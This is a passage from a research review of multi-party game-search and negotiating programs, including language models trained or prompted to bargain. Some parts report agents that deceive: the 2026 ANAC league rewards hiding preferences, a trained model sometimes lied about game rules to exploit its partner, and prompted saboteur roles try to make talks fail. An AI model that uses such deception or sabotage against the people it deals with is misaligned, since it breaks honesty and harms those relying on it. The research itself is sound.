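| Rolit, 4 players | 11.1 | 40.7 | 56.6 | 23.1 |
| Blokus, 4 players | 11.8 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 34.5 |

With pruning, the paranoid rule beats max^n in every game except six-player Chinese Checkers. With Monte Carlo search, max^n wins clearly in every game except Blokus, where the two rules perform about equally. Both programs simulated about the same number of games per move in these matches, roughly 26,000 in three-player Chinese Checkers. More time per move also favoured max^n. In three-player Chinese Checkers, the paranoid program's share of wins fell from 35.5 per cent with a quarter of a second per move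 to 19.0 per cent with five seconds.

Best-Reply Search still assumes that opponents are hostile, but weakens the assumption by letting only the opponent with the most damaging reply move while the others pass. It was usually the best of the three rules when pruning was possible. Baier and Kaisers developed a more flexible version, which limits how many opponents can choose freely and how many moves each can consider. With a quarter of a second per move, it beat max^n in 95 per cent of three-player games of Chinese Checkers, 88 per cent of four-player games and 71 per cent of six-player games. They suggest that the advantage shrinks because a conspiracy of all the other players becomes less realistic as their number grows.

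Looking further ahead does not always help. In four-player tests of a related program, Baier and Kaisers found that looking four moves ahead instead of three won only 48 per cent of games, while looking five moves ahead instead of four won 89 per cent. The fifth move is the program's own next turn, so a shallower search leaves out how the program could follow up its first move.

### A program that changes its rule during the game

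Max^n and the paranoid rule each make one assumption about opponents for the whole game, although the players' relations can change. In a game with a single winner, finishing second is no better than finishing last, so when one player pulls far ahead, the others share an interest in stopping that player, who has good reason to expect attacks.

Zuckerman and colleagues built this reasoning into a program called MP-Mix. Before each move, it estimates every player's position and calculates the gap between the top two. If MP-Mix leads by more than a set threshold, it uses the paranoid rule. If another player leads by more than a second threshold, it chooses the move that leaves that player worst off. Otherwise it uses max^n.

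The first experiment tested only the defensive half of MP-Mix, in Hearts. MP-Mix played against two paranoid programs and one max^n program, and all four looked six moves ahead, so pruning gave no advantage. With its best threshold, MP-Mix's win rate was 6 percentage points higher than its strongest rival's. When a max^n program took MP-Mix's seat, its win rate was 5 percentage points lower than the strongest rival's, and a paranoid program's was 11 points lower.

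In another experiment, max^n programs played the other three seats. The full version of MP-Mix won about 32 per cent of tournaments and the defensive version 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for max^n and just over 20 per cent for the paranoid rule. A version that attacked leaders but never defended its own lead won only 16 per cent. It lost points by attacking the leader, while the other two players benefited without giving up any of their own. A negotiator who punishes a dominant party on behalf of a group can have the same problem.

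The gains were larger in Risk, a board game of territorial conquest. In six-player games with two programs of each type, MP-Mix won 43 per cent, the paranoid rule 30 per cent and max^n 27 per cent. The 43 per cent is the best result from nine thresholds, so it probably overstates MP-Mix's win rate a little, but MP-Mix stayed ahead over most of the threshold range.

To explain the difference between the games, Zuckerman and colleagues proposed a measure called opponent impact, the share of positions in which a player has a move that would worsen another player's prospects. Bingo scores 0 because nobody can affect anyone else's card, and Go Fish scores 1 because a player can always ask another for cards. They sampled positions from play and estimated scores of about 0.35 for Hearts and 0.85 for Risk. *The MP-MIX algorithm* (Zuckerman and Felner, 2011) later added the wall-building game Quoridor,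 and MP-Mix again beat both fixed rules in various settings.

Three games are a small sample for establishing a general relationship. Opponent impact also measures what players can do to each other, but not what they would want to do. Two allies who share a budget might have great power over each other and no reason to use it harmfully. Both power and motive matter to a negotiator deciding how cautiously to plan.

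These games differ greatly from most negotiations because the players cannot make binding deals, and any common interest they have is usually temporary and directed against a third player. The games are best treated as evidence about planning under strongly opposed interests, where worst-case planning should work best. Even there, it often loses to planning based on the simpler assumption that other players will pursue their own interests.

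### Programs that bargain with each other

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. ANAC (2026) lists three existing leagues, for programs that bargain with each other, manage supply chains or bargain with people. For 2027 it adds a fourth, in which a program and a person negotiate as a team.

In the usual format, programs take turns proposing a complete deal until they reach agreement or run out of time. Each program has access to its own payoff for every possible deal, normally on a scale from 0 to 1, but not to the others' payoffs.

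A common way to measure the opposition between two parties in such a test is to plot every deal by its two payoffs and take the distance from (1, 1), where both parties get everything they want, to the nearest deal. This measure depends on a single deal, so it can disagree with the correlation between payoffs. Suppose three deals are possible, worth (1, 1), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The opposition is zero because the first deal is perfect for both parties, but their payoffs have a correlation of −0.34.

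Bargaining programs also differ in how soon they concede. A firm program keeps asking for deals near its maximum until late in the talks, while a conceding one lowers its demands steadily or early. How opposed the parties' interests are should matter to this choice. Suppose two firm parties never agree and get nothing, a firm party gets its favourite deal from a conceding one, and two conceding parties settle on a compromise.

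| | Strongly opposed | Mostly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Firm party's favourite deal (firm, conceding) | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.8 |
| Compromise | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Opposition | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Firmness pays if the share of firm opponents is below | 82 per cent | 6 per cent |

If a share p of opponents are firm, a firm party expects a payoff of 1 − p. In the opposed case, a conceding party expects 0.1p + 0.55(1 − p), which is less than the firm party's payoff when p is below 82 per cent. When interests are mostly aligned, a firm party can gain only 0.05 over the compromise and risks losing 0.8, so it does better than a conceding party only if almost everyone else concedes. If parties kept switching to whichever strategy did better, firm parties would make up 82 per cent of the population in the opposed case, and about two thirds of talks would fail.

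SCML's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) cover a small run with five entrants on the supply-chain league's site. A program that conceded late averaged 5,075 and one that conceded steadily averaged 4,839, but the gap is smaller than its standard error. Each took part in 280 negotiations and scored nothing in at least a quarter of them. The published scores pool all the test settings, so they cannot show whether conceding late did better when interests were more opposed.

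### What a very simple strategy revealed

Many entrants in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) try to infer their opponent's preferences from its offers. Dave de Jonge designed a strategy called MiCRO that doesn't try to do this. *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark* (2022) uses MiCRO to evaluate the competition's early two-party negotiations, which researchers still widely used as a standard test.

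MiCRO ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself and proposes the best one first. It concedes in the smallest possible steps, moving to the next deal on its list only if the opponent has made at least as many different proposals as it has. Otherwise it repeats a randomly chosen earlier proposal. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose, and it never proposes a deal worth less to it than its disagreement payoff.

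In de Jonge's experiments, MiCRO beat leading programs from several earlier competitions. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that it then finished ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. A later analysis of the 2022 entries found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium among them. In such an equilibrium, everyone uses the same strategy and nobody gains by switching to another entry. A strategy can rank ninth on average score and still have this property, because the average also depends on its results against weak entries that few parties would keep using.

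De Jonge concluded that the traditional tests may be too simple to separate good negotiating programs from very good ones. A high score in these tests is therefore weak evidence that a program benefits from predicting what others want. MiCRO does well without trying to make such predictions. De Jonge presents it as a benchmark for other programs and does not recommend it for practical use.

With three or more parties, MiCRO needs a rule for whose concessions to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered the fastest conceder, the slowest and the average. They chose the slowest because two parties that match the fastest can keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party waits, and end up with a deal that mainly benefits the third. In the first version, the talks could get stuck when one party accepted an offer and another rejected it, because acceptances did not count as concessions.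 Counting them solved the problem. The new version beat the winning programs from 2015, 2017 and 2018, and also formed an equilibrium. Matching the slowest party protects MiCRO against exploitation, but it also lets one stubborn party hold up a deal that would benefit everyone.

### An agent that values other parties' payoffs

Most competition programs are designed to maximise their own payoff. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) presents HerbT+, a program that instead maximises a weighted sum of its own payoff and the average payoff of all the parties. HerbT+ has no access to the other parties' payoffs, so it substitutes an estimate of how likely each party is to accept the deal.

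Stern and colleagues compared HerbT+ with 15 top programs from the 2015 to 2018 competitions, in negotiations where a deal could lose value over time. In one set, a deal reached in the last round kept only 20 per cent of its original value. HerbT+ scored 0.533 in that set when scoring was based only on the group's average, and the best rival scored 0.515. When delay did not reduce a deal's value, HerbT+ scored 0.744 and four rivals did better, the best with 0.763.

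Speed explains much of this pattern. Where the penalty for delay was highest, HerbT+ reached agreement after about 50 rounds on average, compared with 57 for the quickest rival and more than 100 for most of the others. Such a penalty gives all the parties a shared interest in finishing, whatever they think of the terms, and a program that gives weight to the group's outcome settles sooner. The comparison also favours HerbT+ because it scores every program on a goal that many of the rivals were not designed to pursue.

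### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The organisers of the main league set a new problem each year. The 2025 problem resembled the one in Benac and colleagues' simulations, because a program had to judge a deal before knowing what later deals would contain. One program, the "centre", negotiated in turn with several "edge" programs, and its payoff depended on the combination of deals it made. Each edge program made a single deal with the centre.

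*Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025) illustrates the problem with Claire, who wants to arrange two separate dinners with friends. If she has only one dinner, Tuesday is worth 0.7 to her, Monday 0.5 and Wednesday 0.4. Dinners on both Monday and Wednesday are worth 0.9, but any other pair is worth 0.3. If Claire plans myopically, she books Tuesday and cannot improve on 0.7. If she books Monday first, she gets 0.9 if the second friend agrees to Wednesday and 0.5 if not, so booking Monday is better when the chance of agreement is above one half. Like the firm considering a joint venture, she gains by planning ahead only if cooperation is likely enough.

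ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) lists RUFL, from Rutgers University, and SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, as joint winners, with UFunATAgent from Tokyo third. RUFL builds a tree of the deals that could follow each agreement and assigns them probabilities, which can reflect cooperative or adversarial partners. It then rejects every offer until the last step, using the offers it receives to estimate how far the other side will concede, and bases its final proposal on that estimate. This league has no penalty for waiting, so RUFL can hold out in a way that would put it at a disadvantage in the negotiations where HerbT+ did best.

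Planning over several deals seems to have accounted for most of the difference in scores among the finalists ranked fourth to twelfth. They scored between 0.36 and 0.65 as the centre, but all scored between 0.08 and 0.09 as an edge, where there was only one deal to make.

The 2026 league returned to two-party talks and rewarded deception, as ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) explains. Each program estimated the other's preferences, and the two divided an extra point according to whose estimate was better. Program A's score was

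score of A = (u − r) / (m − r) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

Here u is A's payoff from the outcome, r is its disagreement payoff and m is its highest possible payoff. The accuracy of A's estimate of B's preferences is τ(A), which runs from 0 to 1, and τ(B) is the accuracy of B's estimate of A's. If τ(A) is 0.8 and τ(B) is 0.4, A gets two thirds of the extra point.

One program's gain from the extra point is the other's loss, so the rule adds pure conflict to a negotiation in which the parties may otherwise share many interests. It also gives them a reason to hide shared preferences, which can make the best joint deal harder to find.

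The 2026 league ended in August with its final session in Bremen. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists ChangAgent first on the season's leaderboard with 5,154 points and AgentNexus_2.0 second with 5,092, after 25,600 negotiations in eight scenarios. The leaderboard is separate from the final standings, and its totals don't distinguish points gained through better deals from points gained through deception.

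### How much the result depends on the field

A tournament score measures how well a strategy does against the other entrants, so the ranking can change when the opponents do. In 2025, UFunATAgent placed eleventh in the qualifying round but third in the final, while ProbaBot fell from second to eighth. Only the 12 best qualifiers reached the final, so programs that had gained most from weak opponents could no longer do so. Differences in the scenarios may also have affected the ranking.

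The competition also leaves out most of the harms that a threat-aware negotiator would plan for. In the standard format, the other parties can do nothing worse than refuse to agree, and each program knows its own disagreement payoff in advance. In Benac and colleagues' games, other players can sign a commitment that hurts a party without its consent. A program that does well in the competition has shown it can handle stubborn opponents, but it has not had to decide whether they would carry out a threat.

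## Agents trained in settings with and without adversaries

The programs in these tournaments follow rules their designers wrote. An agent can instead learn how to plan through training, and its training partners then influence what it learns. One experiment varied both the training partners and a built-in mechanism for detecting threats, and the partners mattered far more. In other experiments, agents that learned only from their own payoffs became greedy towards each other, and cooperation returned when researchers changed the learning rule. This evidence comes from simpler games because Benac and colleagues' learning programs had too little practice to add to it.

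### Assuming that others are friends or foes

An early approach was to tell the program in advance whose side the other players were on. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, adapted Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. Suppose the program takes action a in situation s, the other player takes action b, and the program receives r points and reaches situation s′. It then updates its estimate:

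Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [r + γ V(s′)]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later points. V(s′) is the value of the new situation, which depends on what the other player will do there. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out the two ways of calculating it:

friend: V(s) = the highest Q(s, a, b) over all a and b

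foe: V(s) = max over P of min over b of Σ P(a) Q(s, a, b)

The friend rule assumes that the other player will choose whatever is best for the program. Under the foe rule, the program plans for the worst case and can choose randomly, taking action a with probability P(a). *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, with more players, the program assumes that all its friends work together to raise its payoff and all its foes work together to lower it.

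The joint venture from the previous section shows how a wrong assumption about the partner can hurt the firm. The venture earns the firm 4 points if its partner helps and nothing otherwise, while working alone earns 3. Suppose the firm must buy a licence for 3.5 points before it can do either. Under the friend rule, the firm values having the licence at 4 points, so it buys the licence and enters the venture. It gains half a point if the partner helps and loses 3.5 if not. Under the foe rule, the firm values having the licence at 3 points, so it never buys it and misses half a point whenever the partner would have helped.

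Experience does not correct either mistake. The program learns the payoff from each combination of actions, but neither formula accounts for how often the partner has helped. Once a firm using the friend rule has learned that a successful venture pays 4, it will keep buying licences even if the partner refuses a hundred times in a row. Shoham and colleagues describe an alternative that weights each outcome by how often the other player has chosen the action leading to it.

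The mathematical guarantees for these rules cover few negotiations. The friend rule's guarantee requires a joint action that gives every player its best payoff. The foe rule's requires a saddle point, where each player's worst-case choice is also its best reply to the others. Shoham and colleagues point out that these conditions must hold throughout learning, and that natural examples are hard to find outside pure common interest and pure conflict. The bridge negotiation does not meet the friend rule's condition, because each town wants all the tolls.

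The friend rule can fail even when agents fully share interests. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the simplest version of its method is guaranteed to find the best equilibrium of a one-shot game only if there is a single best one. If two people could meet equally well at the station or the town hall, one may go to the station and the other to the town hall, each expecting to find the other there.

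### A game with an attacking coalition

Later researchers let agents learn through training how cautious to be. In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, Kretchmer and Crandall used the Junior High Game, in which ten players compete for popularity, each starting at 100. Players divide their tokens each round. Tokens they keep protect them from attack, tokens they give to others raise the recipients' popularity, and tokens they use to attack steal popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect.

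The game has mixed motives because all the players can rise together by giving to each other, but a player can rise faster by stealing or by giving less than it receives.

The adversaries are two programs that attack together. Both keep all their tokens in the opening round, which protects them and lets them recognise each other. From then on, each uses every token to attack the weakest player outside the coalition who still has some popularity. Because both choose the same victim, they can overwhelm its defences without communicating. Together they can dominate eight other players who fail to coordinate.

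Earlier agents had dealt badly with this coalition. Agents that evolved without attackers usually lost all their popularity when they faced them. Evolving with attackers taught agents to keep about 90 per cent of their tokens. These agents eliminated 99 per cent of the attackers, but they gave each other so little that their own popularity fell from 100 to about 72 over 30 rounds. Agents tuned to imitate human players ended with an average popularity of 57 and eliminated only half the attackers.

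Kretchmer and Crandall tried three remedies: a fear mechanism, a chat system and different training partners. The fear mechanism gives every other group a score:

fear = ¼ (w₁ × aggression + w₂ × size + w₃ × growth + w₄ × contagion)

Aggression is the share of a group's influence on others that is harmful. Size compares the group's total popularity with that of the agent's own group, so a group one and a half times as popular scores 0.5, and one at least twice as popular scores 1. Growth compares the two groups' recent gains in a similar way, and contagion counts the other agents who have said they are afraid of the group. If the total of these scores passes a threshold, the agent can attack the group, keep more tokens or carry on as before, but it attacks only if it expects enough help.

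Agents can use chat to propose groups, announce what they will do with their tokens, accuse others, express fear, and agree or disagree. They do not have to do what they say, but an agent trusts another player more when that player keeps its word.

The agents' settings evolved over 200 generations. In each generation, 100 sets of settings played 100 games each, and those that ended with higher popularity were more likely to survive, with small random changes. Every training game included the two attackers, so the three training conditions differ only in the other players. These players came from the whole pool in random training. In homogeneous training, they all had the same settings as the agent being evaluated, and in mixed training, half of them did.

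### What fear and training partners changed

The table shows the agents' average final popularity over 100 games. "Attack" means eight agents and the two attackers, and "peace" means ten agents with no attackers.

| Training partners | Chat | Attack, no fear | Attack, fear | Peace, no fear | Peace, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 81.49 | 72.63 | 122.81 | 130.50 |
| Random | Yes | 85.00 | 95.60 | 119.06 | 143.18 |
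| Mixed | No | 136.31 | 135.41 | 239.53 | 225.30 |
| Mixed | Yes | 153.25 | 159.73 | 225.57 | 218.35 |
| Homogeneous | No | 149.04 | 146.51 | 282.94 | 243.40 |
| Homogeneous | Yes | 180.89 | 176.18 | 265.12 | 255.01 |

In groups trained with like-minded peers and without chat, fear made little difference to agents' scores under attack (149.04 without it, 146.51 with it) but lowered them in peace from 282.94 to 243.40. Averaged over all six rows, popularity under attack was 131.0 with or without fear. Chat raised that average by about 22 points, and moving from random to homogeneous training raised it by about 79.

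The exception is random training with chat, where agents with fear were more popular than those without it, both under attack (95.60 against 85.00) and in peace (143.18 against 119.06). The gain under attack is small compared with other variation in the experiment. Randomly trained agents with neither fear nor chat are essentially the same as the earlier evolved agents, which were also trained randomly, yet one version scored 81 and the other 72. A gap of about ten points can therefore arise from minor changes to the program or from chance in how a population evolves.

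Agents trained with random partners defeated the attackers at least as well as those trained in homogeneous groups, eliminating 96 to 99.5 per cent of them compared with 93 to 98 per cent. But they kept about 80 per cent of their tokens while doing so, whereas the homogeneous groups kept about 40 per cent and gave away more than half. The randomly trained agents remained cautious in peace, keeping about 60 per cent of their tokens, compared with about 16 per cent after homogeneous training.

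Training with like-minded partners probably encourages giving because it aligns an agent's interests with theirs. If everyone outside the coalition has the same settings, the popularity an agent gives away goes to copies of itself, so generous settings score well. In random training, that popularity goes to rivals for a place in the next generation. Homogeneous training therefore comes close to rewarding the group's total popularity, although each agent still tries to raise its own.

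Evolution sets the weights and the threshold in the fear formula, and can make the mechanism nearly inactive if it doesn't help. The results show that having the option of fear brought little benefit after this training, but they don't show what would happen to agents that always had to act on fear.

In another test, Kretchmer and Crandall put five trained agents in a game with five of the programs tuned to imitate people. In some games, the human-like programs cooperated until they were powerful, then eliminated the others. Homogeneous agents without fear or chat averaged 200 in these games, while the human-like programs averaged 321. With fear but no chat, the homogeneous agents did slightly worse, averaging 184. Fear might be useful against this threat, and the growth term in its formula should help, but the attackers in training were hostile from the second round, so the agents had no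 practice against players that cooperated first and attacked later.

### Planning depth and concern for the partner

An agent that looks further ahead may cooperate more because it expects to benefit later, or because it cares how the other party fares. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated these reasons by independently setting how far ahead an agent plans and how much it cares about the other party. Their agents calculate each move from a formula and are not trained beforehand, although some update their predictions of the other party during play.

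The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives K = 0.4. Each agent values an outcome at (1 − λ) times its own payoff plus λ times its partner's. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 0.5 weights both payoffs equally. Agents usually choose the action with the higher expected value but occasionally make mistakes.

At λ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent whatever its partner does. Defecting is worth 2 if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. The agent therefore no longer faces a dilemma and cooperates with everyone. Two such agents cooperated with each other in 95 per cent of rounds, while two selfish agents never did. Selfish agents still never cooperated with each other when they were given a program that learned to predict their partner.

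When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it earned on average 4.99 points less than its partner per round, almost the largest gap possible. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, earning nothing while its partner earned 5. Mutual defection would have earned each of them 1 point. The agent's concern for its partner therefore lowered its own score from 1 to 0 but raised the pair's total from 2 to 5, so the result would look like a success if only the total were reported.

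Planning depth had a much smaller effect when both agents had the same λ. The table shows the share of rounds in which both cooperated when one agent planned one, two or three rounds ahead and the other planned only one.

| λ of both agents | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
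| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Deeper planning slightly lowers cooperation at λ = 0.3 and 0.4, where the agent could either cooperate or defect. These partners barely respond to what the agent did in the previous round, so cooperating now brings little cooperation later. The prediction formula can even discourage cooperation. Defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the agent may expect a partner who is used to cooperation to be more tempted to defect.

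The effect reverses against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. At λ = 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation rate from 0.470 to 0.947 and its average payoff from 2.373 to 2.928.

When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, an agent with λ = 0.3 values defecting at 3.5 and cooperating at 3, so planning one round ahead favours defection. Tit-for-tat then defects in the next round, where the agent values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 1, so it prefers to cooperate. It therefore tends to alternate, which fits a cooperation rate of about one half. If the agent plans two rounds ahead, the best plan that starts with cooperation is worth 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, and the best plan that starts with defection is worth 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. The agent cooperates now and plans to defect next round, but it repeats the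 calculation each round and keeps cooperating.

In this experiment, the effect of the planning rule depends on the partner. Looking ahead helps when the partner rewards cooperation, but a negotiator who expects no reward has no reason to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues kept each agent's concern for its partner fixed. They propose letting it rise or fall with the partner's behavior, so that an agent could stop cooperating with a partner who exploits it.

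### Training agents on their own payoffs

Most learning methods make an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it points. If another agent is learning at the same time, both often end up acting greedily. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found the same result in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, where they trained language models from several families in three games: a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels; a division of hats, books and balls; and a new game called Trust-and-Split.

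In Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, every coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other. Each agent has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values the coins more, so the agents have to compare hands. Each sends a message and then says how many coins it wants. If the demands add up to more than ten, the agents share the coins in proportion to their demands.

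If both agents always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, an average of 27.5. If they always give the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50. An agent that is greedy towards a cooperative partner averages 52.5 and leaves the partner with 25. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with K = 0.82, so the conflict is mild. Greed adds only 2.5 points to an agent's average, while mutual greed lowers both averages by 22.5 compared with mutual cooperation. Training each agent on its own payoff still produced greedy agents. They told each other truthfully which hand they held, then demanded all the coins.

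Agents trained to maximize the sum of both payoffs averaged 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, who averaged 50.6. Like the agents with λ = 0.6, they had not learned to withdraw cooperation.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the learning rule

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a learning rule that rewards and punishes the other player. It uses each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

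adjusted advantage = own advantage + c × (own past advantages) × (other's advantage)

Here c is a positive constant, and the sum of past advantages gives more weight to recent rounds. The new term favours actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has been doing badly.

Suppose an agent with the losing hand demands all the coins instead of none. It gains 5 points and its partner loses 50. For simplicity, treat these changes as the two agents' advantages. If c times the past advantages is 0.2, the adjusted advantage is 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −5, and training makes the greedy demand less likely. If it is −0.2, the adjusted advantage is 5 + 10 = 15, and the demand becomes more likely. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents that Duque and colleagues trained behaved much like tit-for-tat.

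Piche and colleagues adapted the rule to a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares the model's average points per round with those of greedy agents and unconditional cooperators. Each cell lists the payoffs in the order the row names the agents.

| Pairing | Hats, books and balls | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
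| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose very little to greedy partners, and they do much better with each other than greedy agents do with each other. The training did not make them generous, since they also exploit partners who never retaliate.

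Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, which the averages don't show. If those two scored what greedy pairs usually score, the other six averaged about 119 and 46 points in the two games, close to the maximum. The method therefore seems to work well or not at all, depending on the run. Piche and colleagues also tried it on Olmo 3, a model from another family, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs broke down.

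They also tested the method with parts removed. Without the added term, the agents became greedy in every run of all three games, even though they still practised against older versions of themselves. With the term but without the older versions, the average fell from 111 to 83 in the game with hats, books and balls, but hardly changed in Trust-and-Split. More varied training partners were therefore necessary in only one game.

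Partners had a larger effect on agents that kept the ordinary learning rule. Piche and colleagues trained the same small model to maximize its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against two partners that could not learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, it learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by giving false information about which hand beats which. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate, because that agent's retaliation made cooperation the most profitable choice.

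Both studies include tests with adversaries, but only one test, a harvesting game in Duque and colleagues' paper, has more than two parties. Five copies of a trained agent shared an orchard with two agents that over-harvested, and apples stopped growing back where none were left. The best agent from ten Advantage Alignment training runs scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent trained to exploit others. No other method averaged more than 0.94, but a typical Advantage Alignment run may score lower than the best one.

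### Rewards with a walk-away floor

Training an agent on its own payoff has been more successful when its partner does not learn and they bargain only over price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized buyer model that was rewarded for the surplus it obtained. The model secured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4, and kept an advantage over sellers playing hostile roles. Price negotiations have few of the joint gains that greedy agents destroyed in Piche and colleagues' games. When several items are at stake, rewarding surplus can have a different drawback, because an agent may learn that any deal is better than none.

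*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, tries to correct this by making a bad deal score worse than no deal. Let ρ be the share of its maximum possible payoff that the agent obtains, and τ the lowest share it should accept. The reward is

- ρ for a deal with ρ of at least τ
- −γ for a deal with ρ below τ
- 0 for no deal

Here γ is the size of the penalty. Suppose τ is 0.4 and γ is 0.5. A deal that gives the agent a fifth of its maximum earns 0.2 under the ordinary reward, so the agent learns to accept it. With the floor, the same deal earns −0.5, so the agent learns to walk away. The floor applies only to negotiations over several items. In price bargaining, a buyer who pays more than its budget already gets a negative score.

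The experiment trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one with the floor and one without. Both were trained against the same frozen opponent, so training partners cannot explain any difference between them. The table shows the average share each copy obtained and, in brackets, the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Negotiation | Ordinary reward | Reward with floor |
|---|---|---|
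| Amazon prices | 0.47 (75) | 0.80 (79) |
| Craigslist prices | 0.60 (89) | 0.65 (87) |
| Camping supplies | 0.58 (78) | 0.58 (76) |
| Deal or No Deal (several items) | 0.55 (90) | 0.70 (78) |
| Job interview (not used in training) | 0.63 (91) | 0.70 (83) |

In Deal or No Deal, the agent with the floor made fewer but better deals. The deals also left less joint value unused, with an efficiency score of 0.50 instead of 0.29. If the average shares cover only completed deals, counting failed talks as zero reduces the agent's lead from 0.15 to about 0.05 in Deal or No Deal and from 0.07 to about 0.01 in the job interview. The floor did not change the average share in the talks over camping supplies.

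The largest gain was in Amazon price bargaining, where the floor does not apply. The agent opened with much lower offers there, and *The Art of Saying No* suggests that it had carried over from the other tasks a willingness to walk away. The experiment did not check this explanation by training the agent only on negotiations over several items and then testing it on prices.

The floor also differs from a real alternative to a deal, because in most of these negotiations an agent that walks away gets nothing. Its actual payoff would therefore be higher if it accepted a fifth of its maximum than if it refused. Training changes what the agent is rewarded for, which makes its refusal credible, just as a union leader's promise to members makes a strike threat credible. This helps the agent if the other side gives way. If both sides had a floor of 0.6 and their interests were so opposed that their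 shares always added up to 1, they could never agree. If their interests were closely aligned, many deals would satisfy both floors. The experiment did not test two sides trained to hold out, because the opponent had no floor.

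## Language models negotiating with cooperative, greedy and hostile counterparts

Researchers can change how a language model negotiates without training it, for example by assigning it a cooperative, greedy or hostile role in its prompt. In experiments that do this, greedy and hostile parties tend to make agreement less likely, but the effect is clearly large only when the greedy party writes the final offer. Tougher instructions can help the party that gets them, partly because most models agree to deals readily. Very few of the experiments change how a model plans while keeping everything else the same.

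### One greedy or hostile party among six

Early tests of negotiating models had only two parties. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) extended them to six parties, who have to settle five issues about a building project. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has a secret score for each option and a threshold, the lowest total it will accept. The project's leader writes the final deal after 24 turns of discussion, and the funder has a veto. A deal succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the leader and the funder. In the basic game, 55 of the possible deals meet this condition.

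Cooperative parties are told to seek a balanced deal and to prefer any deal above their threshold to none. Greedy parties are told to maximise their own score while still aiming for agreement. A saboteur scores more if the talks fail than under any deal, and its instructions suggest isolating one party by promoting deals that party will oppose. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe these roles as weights on the parties' scores, with a negative weight on the score of the saboteur's target. But the models receive only the verbal instructions, so they may not apply these weights.

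The table shows how often GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, reached a successful deal when it played all six parties.

| Roles | At least five parties satisfied (%) | All six satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 33 |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65 | 15 |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57 | 30 |
| Greedy leader | 27 | 9 |
| Saboteur without an assigned target | 63 | – |
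| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58 | – |

Each row covers about 20 games. The 54-point drop with a greedy leader is about four times its standard error, but each of the other drops is less than twice its standard error. Some of the saboteur's apparent effect may also come from the scoring. With a saboteur, a deal has to satisfy all five other parties, whereas in the cooperative game it can leave out any one party except the leader and the funder.

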